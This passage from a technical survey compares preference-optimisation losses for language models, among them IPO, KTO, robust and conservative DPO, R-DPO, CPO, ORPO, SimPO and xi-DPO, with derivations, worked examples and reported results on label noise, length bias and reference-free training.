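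Nobody knows $g$, but single judgements can replace it. Let $I$ be 1 if people chose the first answer of a pair and 0 if they chose the second. When both answers are independent samples from $\mu$, fitting the gap to $I/\beta$ by least squares gives the same policy as fitting it to the true target, because the errors average out. Each recorded pair can also enter the data in both orders. With the chosen answer first, the gap is $h$ and its target is $1/\beta$. With the rejected answer first, the gap is $-h$ and its target is 0. The average of the two squared errors is

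$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\left(h - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\right)^2 + h^2\right] = \left(h - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2 + \tfrac{1}{4\beta^2}$$

The last term is a constant, so the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\left(\rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \rho_\theta(x,y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

In the worked pair from the DPO derivation, the log-ratios are +2 and −1, so the gap is 3. With beta at 0.1, the target is 5 and the loss is 4. Training widens the gap until it reaches 5. At a gap of 7, the loss would also be 4, but the gradient would narrow the gap.

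If many people judge the same pair and disagree, each loss settles on a compromise. For a pair considered by itself, with beta at 0.1, the gaps are:

| Share preferring the chosen answer | Gap under DPO | Gap under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 75% | 11.0 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 22.0 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | no limit | 5.0 |

IPO also has limits. When each pair has one judgement, the target is 5 whether the chosen answer won narrowly or overwhelmingly. The target is also relative to the reference model, and *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a pair can have zero IPO loss and still be in the wrong order. In the worked pair, the rejected answer's log-probability under the reference model is 22 higher than the chosen answer's. A perfect fit reduces that gap to 17, which leaves the rejected answer about 24 million times as likely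 as the chosen one. And since the loss contains only the difference between two log-ratios, both can rise or fall together without changing the loss. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) criticises IPO for controlling the ratio between two answers but not how far either answer's probability moves from the reference model's.

Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on small artificial problems. In one, the reference model gives three possible answers equal probability. In the data, the first answer beats the other two and the second beats the third. DPO pushes the first answer's probability towards 100% at any value of beta, whereas IPO's loss with beta at 1 is lowest when that probability is about 45%.

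### How far the gaps grow in practice

Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, measured the gaps in real training runs. They trained seven models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters and from five model families, on competition mathematics problems that each had a correct and an incorrect solution. Beta was 0.1 for both losses, so IPO's target was 5. DPO's gap reached between 204 and 1,540, depending on the model, while IPO's ended between 0.5 and 7.2. (Xu and colleagues call this gap the margin. Multiplying it by beta gives the margin in the sense used above.)

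DPO produces much larger gaps than IPO, but the exact sizes vary too much between runs to mean much. When Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment four times on one model with different random seeds, DPO's gap after 1,000 steps ranged from 152 to 2,219, and IPO's from 4.9 to 7.1. A pair's own gradient can't easily explain such large gaps under DPO, because at a gap of 204 the pair's weight in the gradient is about one in 700 million. Xu and colleagues show that harder pairs dominate the updates by then. All pairs share the model's parameters, so those updates can keep widening gaps that are already large.

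Xu and colleagues didn't test whether the larger gaps made the seven models' answers worse. They did train three other models, with 8 to 9 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback and test them on IFEval, which automatically checks whether a model has followed instructions. DPO, which doesn't limit the gaps, scored slightly higher than IPO on all three (65.1%, 60.6% and 71.9%, against 64.2%, 59.7% and 70.3%), though some of the differences are within the variation between runs.

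Xu and colleagues also state that accuracy on AIME, a harder mathematics competition, peaks at gaps of 10 to 30 and then declines, but they report a correlation of only 0.13 between gap and accuracy. In another of their experiments, which used a related loss, final gaps ranged from 341 to 1,605 while accuracy at picking the preferred answer stayed between 49% and 52%. IPO limits the gap, as Azar and colleagues intended, but these results give little reason to think that a large gap is harmful in itself.

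### One loss with a choice of function

The IFEval comparison used the same beta for DPO and IPO, which doesn't restrain the policy equally in the two losses. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, explain why by treating both as versions of one loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[f(z)\big], \qquad z = \beta\big(\rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

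They start from the observation that fitting a reward to comparisons is a classification problem: given two answers, predict which one people chose. The natural loss would count wrong predictions, but a count has no useful gradient, so statisticians replace it with a smoother function $f$ of the margin $z$. The function must slope downwards at 0, so that training starts by favouring the chosen answer. Three standard choices correspond to three preference losses:

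| Loss | $f(z)$ | Slope at $z = 0.3$ | Slope at $z = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (logistic) | $\log(1 + e^{-z})$ | −0.43 | −0.05 |
| IPO (squared) | $(z - 1)^2$ | −1.4 | +4 |
| SLiC (hinge) | $\max(0, 1 - z)$ | −1 | 0 |

Training widens the gap when the loss has a negative slope and narrows it when the slope is positive. As the margin grows, DPO's slope gets closer to zero but stays negative. Past a margin of 1, the hinge loss has zero slope and IPO's slope is positive. The squared loss here has its minimum at a gap of $1/\beta$ instead of the $1/(2\beta)$ in Azar and colleagues' version, so matching their target requires doubling $\beta$. The hinge loss is the first part of SLiC-HF's loss, with log-ratios in place of log-probabilities and without the SFT term. Tang and colleagues also list functions that nobody had yet used for preference training, such as the exponential loss, $e^{-z}$.

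Early in training, when the gaps are small, the smooth versions all behave like IPO. Writing $h$ for the gap, a second-order expansion gives

$$\mathbb{E}[f(\beta h)] \approx f(0) + f'(0)\,\beta\,\mathbb{E}[h] + \tfrac{1}{2} f''(0)\,\beta^2\,\mathbb{E}[h^2]$$

The middle term rewards wider gaps, because $f'(0)$ is negative, and the last term penalises large ones. The ratio $|f''(0)/f'(0)|$ sets the strength of the penalty relative to the reward. It is 1 for the squared loss and one half for the logistic loss, so DPO needs about twice the beta for the same relative penalty at the start of training. The difference grows later, because the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap widens if the same response in a pair is always preferred.

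This penalty covers only the answers in the dataset, unlike the KL penalty. Tang and colleagues tracked both penalties while training on the Reddit summarisation data. They moved together when beta was large, but diverged when beta was small and the policy had moved far from the reference policy.

They then compared the functions over a wide range of betas, using an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the judge. For every function, quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, and the peaks were about equally high. The squared loss peaked at a beta of about 1 and most of the others at about 10. In a second test, the language model PaLM 2 judged 2,000 summaries. The functions again performed about equally well, and the choice of beta mattered more than the choice of function.

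Six of IPO's seven authors also worked on this study, which found no clear advantage for IPO once beta was tuned. Tang and colleagues add that DPO behaves reasonably well in practice because preferences are almost never unanimous. People do disagree, but a dataset with one judgement per pair doesn't record their disagreement. DPO probably works on such data because training stops long before the reward gaps become infinite, and because the model can't fit every pair separately when pairs share parameters.

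### Mislabelled pairs

The Bradley–Terry model accounts for disagreement over answers of similar quality, but raters can also mislabel a pair by mistake, even when the preference is obvious. The usual way to model these mistakes is to give every label the same probability $\varepsilon$ of being reversed. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which amounts to an $\varepsilon$ of 5% because half of the random answers will be right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a range of 5% to 20% for most real annotation.

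Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's authors, proposed conservative DPO in 2023. It mixes the loss for the recorded label with the loss for the opposite label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cDPO}} = (1 - \varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_w, y_l) + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_l, y_w)$$

This is the same as training DPO as if a fraction $1 - \varepsilon$ of people preferred the chosen answer. The loss is lowest at a margin of $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, which is 2.2 when $\varepsilon$ is 10%. With beta at 0.1, that margin corresponds to a gap of 22. So conservative DPO also removes the infinite gap that Azar and colleagues objected to, while keeping the logistic loss.

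Labels that are actually wrong have a similar effect. When Xu and colleagues reversed 5%, 10% and 20% of the labels in their mathematics data, DPO's gap fell from 1,041 to 114, 97 and 64. The formula predicts 29, 22 and 14, so the measured gaps were about four times as large as predicted, though they fell in the predicted proportions. In the IFEval test, conservative DPO scored about a point below ordinary DPO on each of the three models.

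Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, argue that conservative DPO is biased, because its average over noisy labels differs from the loss on clean ones. Their alternative, robust DPO, subtracts the opposite-label loss instead of adding it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rDPO}} = \frac{(1 - \varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_w, y_l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_l, y_w)}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

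To see why this works, write $L_+$ for the DPO loss on the correct label and $L_-$ for the loss on the reversed one. The dataset contains the correct label with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and the reversed one with probability $\varepsilon$, so the average loss is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)L_+ - \varepsilon L_-\big] + \varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)L_- - \varepsilon L_+\big]}{1-2\varepsilon} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}\,L_+ = L_+$$

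Conservative DPO subtracts $\varepsilon$ from each pair's weight in the DPO gradient, while robust DPO adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon$ at 10%, the worked pair's weight falls from 0.426 to 0.326 under conservative DPO and rises to 0.551 under robust DPO. Robust DPO therefore gives more weight to every pair, including mislabelled ones, and depends on the correctly labelled pairs to outweigh them.

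Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, robust DPO trained on noisy labels needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as much data as DPO trained on clean labels, where $\varepsilon$ is the noise rate. That is 1.6 times as much at 10% noise and 25 times as much at 40%.

Their main experiment was based on the film-review task from the DPO paper. They removed pairs whose rewards were nearly equal, then reversed 40% of the labels. After 1,000 training steps, the average reward was 0.99 for robust DPO, the same as for DPO on clean labels. It was 0.90 for SLiC, 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for conservative DPO and 0.82 for IPO. Applying the same correction to a reward model raised PPO's average reward from 0.78 to 0.94. On Anthropic's dialogue data, with $\varepsilon$ set to 10%, robust DPO improved Llama 2 7B's win rate over SFT by 51%, against 46% for DPO and 39% for conservative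 DPO.

The film-review experiment suits robust DPO unusually well, because the errors were random and frequent and their rate was known. Real annotators make more mistakes on some pairs than on others, and developers have to choose $\varepsilon$ by trial and error. Robust DPO also has a theoretical problem when each pair has only one label. As the margin grows, the subtracted term grows with it, so the loss for that pair falls without limit and its weight never drops below $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$. DPO gives less weight to pairs that the policy has already learned. Chowdhury and colleagues' proofs avoid this problem by assuming that the model's scores are bounded.

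A more recent approach estimates the uncertainty of each pair instead of assuming one error rate for all of them. Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, first trains a separate model to predict how likely people are to prefer each answer, then trains the policy on those probabilities. Zhang proves a tighter bound on the error for this method than for DPO with win-or-lose labels. Unlike DPO, the method requires training an extra model.

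### Learning from one label per answer

All these losses need two answers to the same prompt, but chatbot users more often see one answer and approve or disapprove of it. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) developed a loss for such data, called Kahneman–Tversky optimisation. It is a pointwise loss, meaning it scores each answer separately, whereas the pairwise losses above depend only on the difference between two answers' scores.

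The name comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gambles. In this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point $z_0$, such as what they already have. A gain of size $g$ is worth $g^{\alpha}$, and a loss of the same size is worth $-\lambda g^{\alpha}$. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, the median $\alpha$ was 0.88 and the median $\lambda$ was 2.25. An $\alpha$ below 1 means that each further dollar matters less. A $\lambda$ above 1 means that a loss matters more than a gain of the same size, which is called loss aversion. At the median $\lambda$, losing $100 hurts more than twice as much as winning $100 pleases.

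KTO replaces the money with the answer's log-ratio. It also replaces the power function, which makes training numerically unstable, with the logistic function:

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(\rho_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - \rho_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big]$$

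The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are both 1 by default, and $\lambda_y$ is whichever applies to the answer. Suppose the reference point is 1 and beta is 0.1. The loss for each answer in the worked pair is then calculated without using the other answer. The chosen answer, with a log-ratio of 2, has a value of $\sigma(0.1) = 0.525$ and a loss of 0.475. The rejected answer, with a log-ratio of −1, has a value of $\sigma(0.2) = 0.550$ and a loss of 0.450.

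The reference point is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which is the average log-ratio of the policy's own answers. A good answer's log-ratio therefore has to exceed this average. Sampling answers to estimate the divergence would be slow, so KTO pairs each prompt in a batch with the answer to a different prompt, averages the resulting log-ratios and replaces a negative average with zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is biased. KTO treats the reference point as a constant when computing the gradient, even though it depends on the policy.

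KTO's update on an answer is largest when the log-ratio equals the reference point, and it shrinks as the log-ratio moves away in either direction. DPO's update is largest on the pairs that the model ranks most wrongly, whereas KTO largely ignores an answer whose log-ratio strongly conflicts with its label. This limits the harm from mislabelled examples, but it also means the model learns little from difficult examples that are labelled correctly.

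Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, splitting each preference pair into one good and one bad example for KTO. After SFT, the two methods performed about equally well. Without SFT, KTO did better on the Llama models, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters, but there was no significant difference on the Pythia models. The researchers also used KTO to train Mistral 7B on one answer per prompt, which reduced the data by 72%. GPT-4 preferred this model's answers to human-written ones 63% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO with the full data. When human judges compared the fully trained versions with the human-written answers, KTO won 72.9% of 214 comparisons and DPO won 62.1%.

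KTO also worked with unbalanced data. A Llama 7B model trained with KTO still outperformed one trained with DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples and gave the rest more weight to compensate. On another model, replacing DPO with KTO raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 40.0% to 53.5%, but lowered a score for multilingual question answering from 36.5 to 31.2.

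### Does prospect theory explain the results?

Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that preference losses work partly because they reflect human biases in judging outcomes. They define a class of human-aware losses, which value an answer's log-ratio relative to a reference point. The class includes DPO and PPO but not SLiC. In their tests, losses in the class matched or outperformed the two tested losses outside it at every model size, but the difference was significant only for models with at least 13 billion parameters.

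Changing KTO's value function also made it worse. Fixing the reference point at zero lowered scores by 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Using a logarithmic value function like DPO's, which keeps producing large training updates for badly wrong answers, lowered them by 11.0 and 9.4 points. These results suggest that the reference point and the S-shaped curve both help.

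However, Ethayarajh and colleagues don't show that the curve works because people think that way. Their definition requires only that value never decreases as the log-ratio rises, so it includes loss functions with no loss aversion, such as KTO with its default settings. When they gave bad answers twice the weight of good ones, close to the human figure of 2.25, the score on BIG-Bench Hard fell from 52.6% to 30.5%. They generally recommend giving good answers the same total weight as bad ones, or slightly more. Readers never see a log-ratio, which describes how training has changed the model, and Ethayarajh and colleagues say that people almost certainly judge text differently from monetary gambles. A simpler explanation for much of KTO's success is that it learns little from examples whose labels look wrong.

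That tolerance is a drawback when people genuinely disagree. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that, for a prompt with two possible answers and equal weights, each KTO update makes the majority's answer relatively more likely. They present this as an advantage, since DPO can leave the minority's answer ahead if the reference model strongly favours it. But the result holds for any majority, so KTO keeps pushing the policy towards a single answer even when only 51% of people prefer it, whereas DPO would stop at a small gap. They acknowledge that favouring the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

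## Losses without a reference model and the control of length (2024)

IPO, KTO and the losses for noisy labels all use log-ratios, so they need a reference model. SLiC-HF and RRHF had worked without one in 2023, and several groups returned to that idea in 2024. They objected that DPO's reference model takes up memory and computing time, and that models trained with DPO wrote longer answers without writing better ones.

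The reference model adds modest overhead to training. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) compares DPO with its own reference-free loss on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Dropping the reference model cut training time by about 20% and peak memory by about 10%, and DPO could match the memory saving by running the reference model beforehand. Length is the more serious problem, because it affects the answers themselves and distorts their scores when judges favour long answers.

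### Length exploitation and R-DPO

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on Anthropic's dialogues and on the Reddit summaries. The answers people preferred were only slightly longer on average than those they rejected, at 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for the dialogues and 37.9 against 35.2 for the summaries. Yet the trained models' answers were about twice as long as those in the data, and a lower beta made them longer still.

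To find the cause, Park and colleagues used DPO's implicit reward to score answers from the dataset and answers from the policy. The reward had little or no relation to length for the dataset answers, but length explained between 30% and 46% of the variation in reward for the policy's answers. They were surprised to find DPO exploiting errors on unfamiliar text, as reinforcement learning does, because DPO never samples from the policy during training.

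The loss itself may contribute to longer answers, because a log-ratio is a sum over tokens and small changes can add up to a large total in a long answer. In the worked pair from the DPO derivation, training has moved one answer up and the other down by 0.05 per token, but the 40-token answer's log-ratio is twice as large in magnitude as the 20-token answer's. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) offers a proof that DPO is sensitive to length, and reports that changing how the loss computes likelihood shortened answers by 10% to 40% while improving performance.

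Park and colleagues' remedy, length-regularised DPO (R-DPO), subtracts a penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the reward in the KL-penalised objective. Repeating DPO's derivation with the reward $r(x,y) - \alpha|y|$, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens, gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{R\text{-}DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\rho_\theta(x,y_l) + \alpha|y_w| - \alpha|y_l|\big)\Big]$$

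The new term raises the longer answer's score, which explains part of people's preference by length alone and leaves less for the policy to learn. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, the chosen answer's 20 extra tokens raise the worked pair's margin from 0.3 to 0.5 and lower its weight in the gradient from 0.426 to 0.378. If the chosen answer had been 20 tokens shorter than the rejected one, the weight would have risen to 0.475.

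GPT-4 compared the models' answers with the chosen answers in the datasets. At the same beta, the penalty made answers much shorter without significantly changing the win rate. The benefit was clearer between models whose answers were equally long. Models trained with a low beta and the penalty wrote answers as long as those of models trained with a beta of 0.5 and no penalty, but their win rates were nearly 20% higher on dialogue and nearly 15% higher on summaries.

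With the penalty, the model also kept improving for longer during training. On dialogue, ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of a pass through the data, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the SFT model's. The penalised model improved for two passes and finished with a higher win rate and answers about half as long. Park and colleagues suspect that DPO quickly exploits the judge's bias towards longer answers and then fails to learn subtler features. They tested only one model size, and their method works only on flaws that developers can identify in advance and measure.

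### CPO: a uniform reference

Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) comes from machine translation, where *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024) aimed to bring models of 7 to 13 billion parameters closer to GPT-4's standard. *InPars+* (2025) explains that SFT's results depend on the quality of the human translations, and that SFT can't teach a model to reject the errors in them. CPO therefore collects three translations of each text, from a human, a stronger model and the model being trained, and uses an automatic metric to decide which to prefer.

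The loss replaces DPO's reference model with a uniform distribution, which gives every answer the same probability. That probability cancels when the loss compares two answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(s_w - s_l)\big) + \lambda\, s_w\Big], \qquad s = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The second term is SFT on the chosen answer. It keeps good answers likely, which the first term alone doesn't guarantee.

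However, the reference model also corrected for length. Long answers have low log-probabilities under both models, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the effect of length. In the worked pair, the chosen answer's summed log-probability is −50 and the rejected answer's is −31. Without the correction, CPO puts the rejected answer 19 ahead, whereas DPO puts the chosen answer 3 ahead. To reverse CPO's order, training has to make the 40-token chosen answer more probable than the 20-token rejected one. Meng and colleagues argue that this inflates the probability of long sequences in general. In their experiments, CPO's answers were on average 50% longer than those from their own loss.

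### ORPO: preference training during SFT

Odds-ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combines SFT and preference training in one stage, so it can start from a model that has only learned to predict text. As *RainbowPO* (2024) points out, it resembles CPO in using an SFT term and no reference model, but it also adjusts for length. It works with the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities:

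$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{1 - p_\theta(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{1 - p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

In the worked pair, $p_\theta$ is 0.287 for the chosen answer and 0.212 for the rejected one. Their log-odds are −0.912 and −1.311, a gap of 0.399, which gives a preference term of 0.513 before it is multiplied by $\lambda$. The SFT term is 1.25. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the preference term adds only about 6% to the gradient on the chosen answer's log-probability.

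*ORPO* (2024) justifies using odds on the grounds that both parts of the loss are trained at once. While the model is still learning what answers to the task look like, a strong push against the rejected answer also suppresses tokens that good answers use. In the worked pair, the gap in log-odds (0.399) is larger than the gap in log-probability (0.30), so a smaller change in the probabilities is enough to satisfy the loss. This depends on the length adjustment, because the unadjusted probability of a whole answer is so small that dividing it by 1 minus itself makes no practical difference.

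Training in one stage may not be the best use of ORPO, since Meng and colleagues had better results when they ran SFT first.

### SimPO: average log-probability and a target margin

Simple preference optimisation (SimPO), Meng and colleagues' own loss, has no SFT term. It scores each answer by its average log-probability per token, $a$, and requires the chosen answer to win by a target margin $\gamma$:

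$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(a_w - a_l) - \gamma\big)\big], \qquad a = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{|y|}$$

RRHF had already scored answers by their average log-probability in 2023. Meng and colleagues justify this average by arguing that training should reward what the model uses when it writes. DPO instead rewards improvement over a reference model, which is absent when the model answers a user. Among training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ordered correctly, almost half had a lower average log-probability for the chosen answer than for the rejected one. The argument is loose, because ordinary sampling picks one token at a time and never computes an average over the answer, although some search methods do rank whole answers this way.

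In the worked pair, SimPO compares −1.25 with −1.55. With beta at 2, the difference of 0.30 becomes 0.6, and subtracting a target margin of 1 leaves −0.4. The loss is 0.913. Without the target margin, the loss would be 0.437 and the pair's weight would fall from 0.599 to 0.354. The target margin therefore increases the weight on pairs that are already in the right order. The loss keeps falling after the gap exceeds the target margin, so the margin doesn't stop the gap from growing, unlike IPO's target.

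The losses treat the same pair quite differently:

| Loss | Settings | Chosen score | Rejected score | Margin after adjustments | Preference loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | β = 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.554 | 0.426 |
| R-DPO | β = 0.1, α = 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| CPO | β = 0.1 | −5.0 | −3.1 | −1.9 | 2.039 | 0.870 |
| ORPO | before weighting by λ | −0.912 | −1.311 | 0.399 | 0.513 | 0.402 |
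| SimPO | β = 2, γ = 1 | −2.5 | −3.1 | −0.4 | 0.913 | 0.599 |

Meng and colleagues removed each part of SimPO in turn and tested the results on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions on which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with its own. They measured the length-controlled win rate, which adjusts statistically for the judge's preference for longer answers. For a Mistral 7B model, removing the division by length lowered the win rate from 21.5% to 11.9%, below DPO's 15.1%, and the model produced long, repetitive text. Setting the target margin to zero instead lowered the win rate to 16.8%.

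As Meng and colleagues raised the target margin, the model ordered more held-out pairs correctly, but its win rate rose and then fell. The chosen answers also became less likely.

### What restrains the policy

SimPO has no KL penalty to keep the policy near its starting point. Meng and colleagues credit a low learning rate, varied training data and language models' general resistance to forgetting with keeping it close anyway. They measured the KL divergence on held-out chosen answers and found it reasonably small. But those answers came from a dataset, so the measurement doesn't show how far the policy had moved on text it generates itself. They concede that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while the model degenerates.

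In *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization*, Li and Xu (2026) kept SimPO's loss but replaced the average log-probability with measures of how evenly an answer spreads information across its tokens. One early version rewarded only a low standard deviation of the token log-probabilities. A Mistral 7B model trained on it wrote answers nearly five times as long as before, and its length-controlled win rate fell from 19% to 5%. Li and Xu think the model learned to write lengthy nonsense because it lowers the standard deviation. Their final version performed about as well as SimPO.

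Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, explain what SimPO has in place of the KL penalty. The KL divergence from a uniform distribution is a constant minus the policy's entropy, $\mathcal{H}(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\log \pi(y \mid x)]$, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. Replacing the reference model with a uniform distribution therefore turns the usual objective into maximum-entropy reinforcement learning:

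$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \beta\, \mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The policy that maximises expected reward plus $\beta$ times its entropy is proportional to $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log \pi(y \mid x)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, as in DPO. Substituting this reward into the model gives CPO's preference term. To reach SimPO, Çağatan and Akgün add the division by length and the target margin, and they state that neither follows from the derivation. The theory therefore explains why a loss can do without a reference model, but it doesn't explain these two additions, which Meng and colleagues found essential.

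Çağatan and Akgün then tested whether entropy could replace the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries, changing only the penalty. At a learning rate that suited the KL penalty, every model trained with an entropy bonus over-optimised, exploiting the reward model instead of writing better summaries. At a tenth of that rate, the smallest model improved on SFT, but it did about as well with the bonus set to zero. The 2.8-billion-parameter model did not beat SFT with any of six bonus sizes, even when that lower rate was halved.

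They explain that the KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference model and so pulls it back, whereas an entropy bonus rewards the policy for making its answers less likely, however far it has already drifted. Penalising entropy instead prevented the collapse of the 1-billion-parameter model but not of the 2.8-billion one. They ran each setting once, on one task, so differences between model sizes may be due to chance, but the contrast with the KL penalty was large.

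SimPO avoids the worst of this because it trains on a fixed set of answers. Çağatan and Akgün also suggest that the target margin partly replaces the reference model. DPO's margin is beta times the gap in log-probability between the two answers under the policy, minus beta times the same gap under the reference model. The reference term acts as a target that varies from pair to pair, whereas SimPO's target is the constant $\gamma$. In a DPO run on the smallest Pythia model, the reference term stayed within a fairly narrow range, which suggests that a constant could replace it. But the measurement averaged over batches, which hides differences between pairs. A reference model also doesn't guarantee small gaps in offline training, since DPO's gaps reached hundreds or thousands in the mathematics runs of 2026.

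### Replacing SimPO's settings

SimPO needs no reference model, but it adds a setting, the target margin $\gamma$. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, show how much this margin can matter. When they trained Pythia-2.8B on pairs whose answers differed little in reward, with beta at 2, lowering $\gamma$ from 6 to 1 raised the win rate from 3% to 49%. On pairs with large differences in reward, with beta at 10, the same change lowered the win rate from 31% to 30%.

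The two settings also interact, because the gradient of the loss with respect to the gap $d$ in average log-probability has magnitude $\beta\,[1 - \sigma(\beta d - \gamma)]$. Ignoring $\gamma$, doubling $\beta$ from 5 to 10 raises this magnitude from 4.6 to 9.9 for a wrongly ordered pair with a gap of −0.5, and lowers it from 0.38 to 0.07 for a correctly ordered pair with a gap of 0.5. $\beta$ therefore affects which pairs the model learns from most, and its best value depends on the mix of pairs in the dataset.

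ξ-DPO (xi-DPO) removes beta by dividing the gap by the size of the two scores:

$$m = \frac{a_w - a_l}{|a_w + a_l|}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\xi\text{-DPO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{LeakyReLU}(\xi - m)^2\big]$$

Multiplying both scores by beta would leave $m$ unchanged. Log-probabilities are never positive, so $m$ lies between −1 and 1. In the worked pair, $m$ is 0.30/2.80, or 0.107. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones almost to zero, so pairs that have passed the target $\xi$ have little further effect. Without it, the squared error would pull these pairs back towards $\xi$, as IPO's squared error does towards its own target.

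Developers compute $m$ for every pair before training and set $\xi$ at a high percentile of those values. Fan and colleagues use the 95th percentile when a strong reward model chose the pairs, because such a model can separate answers of similar quality, and the 99.9th when a weaker model chose them. On their four datasets, $\xi$ ranged from 0.28 to 0.90. A target of 0.35 is met when the rejected answer's average log-probability is about twice as far below zero as the chosen answer's, and a target of 0.90 is met when it is 19 times as far.

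ξ-DPO's length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 1.9 to 3.3 points higher than those of tuned SimPO on all four datasets. On a task where the model writes database queries and a program checks the results, it scored 69.0% against SimPO's 68.7%. Small changes to the percentile made little difference, but choosing the wrong category could be disastrous. Using the 99.9th percentile where the 95th was appropriate cut one Llama 3 model's win rate from 57.5% to 19.2%, below the 24.0% it had before training. ξ-DPO thus replaces a search over two settings with a choice that developers still have to get right.

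Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, keep SimPO's loss but give each pair its own target margin. Their method, RMiPO, uses pointwise mutual information, which measures how much the prompt raises the probability of an answer:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(y \mid x) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the answer's probability without the prompt. A stock phrase such as "That's a great question" is likely after almost any prompt, so its raw log-probability says little about relevance. Subtracting $\log \pi_\theta(y)$ removes this general popularity. If $\Delta$ is the chosen answer's mutual information minus the rejected answer's, the target margin is

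$$\gamma(x,y_w,y_l) = 0.3 + (1.6 - 0.3)\,e^{-\max(0,\,\Delta)}$$

When the prompt favours the rejected answer or neither answer, the target is 1.6. It falls to 0.78 when $\Delta$ is 1 and 0.36 when $\Delta$ is 3. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the model can't yet tell apart. Over whole answers, differences of 3 or more are probably common, so the target would mostly be near one end of its range.

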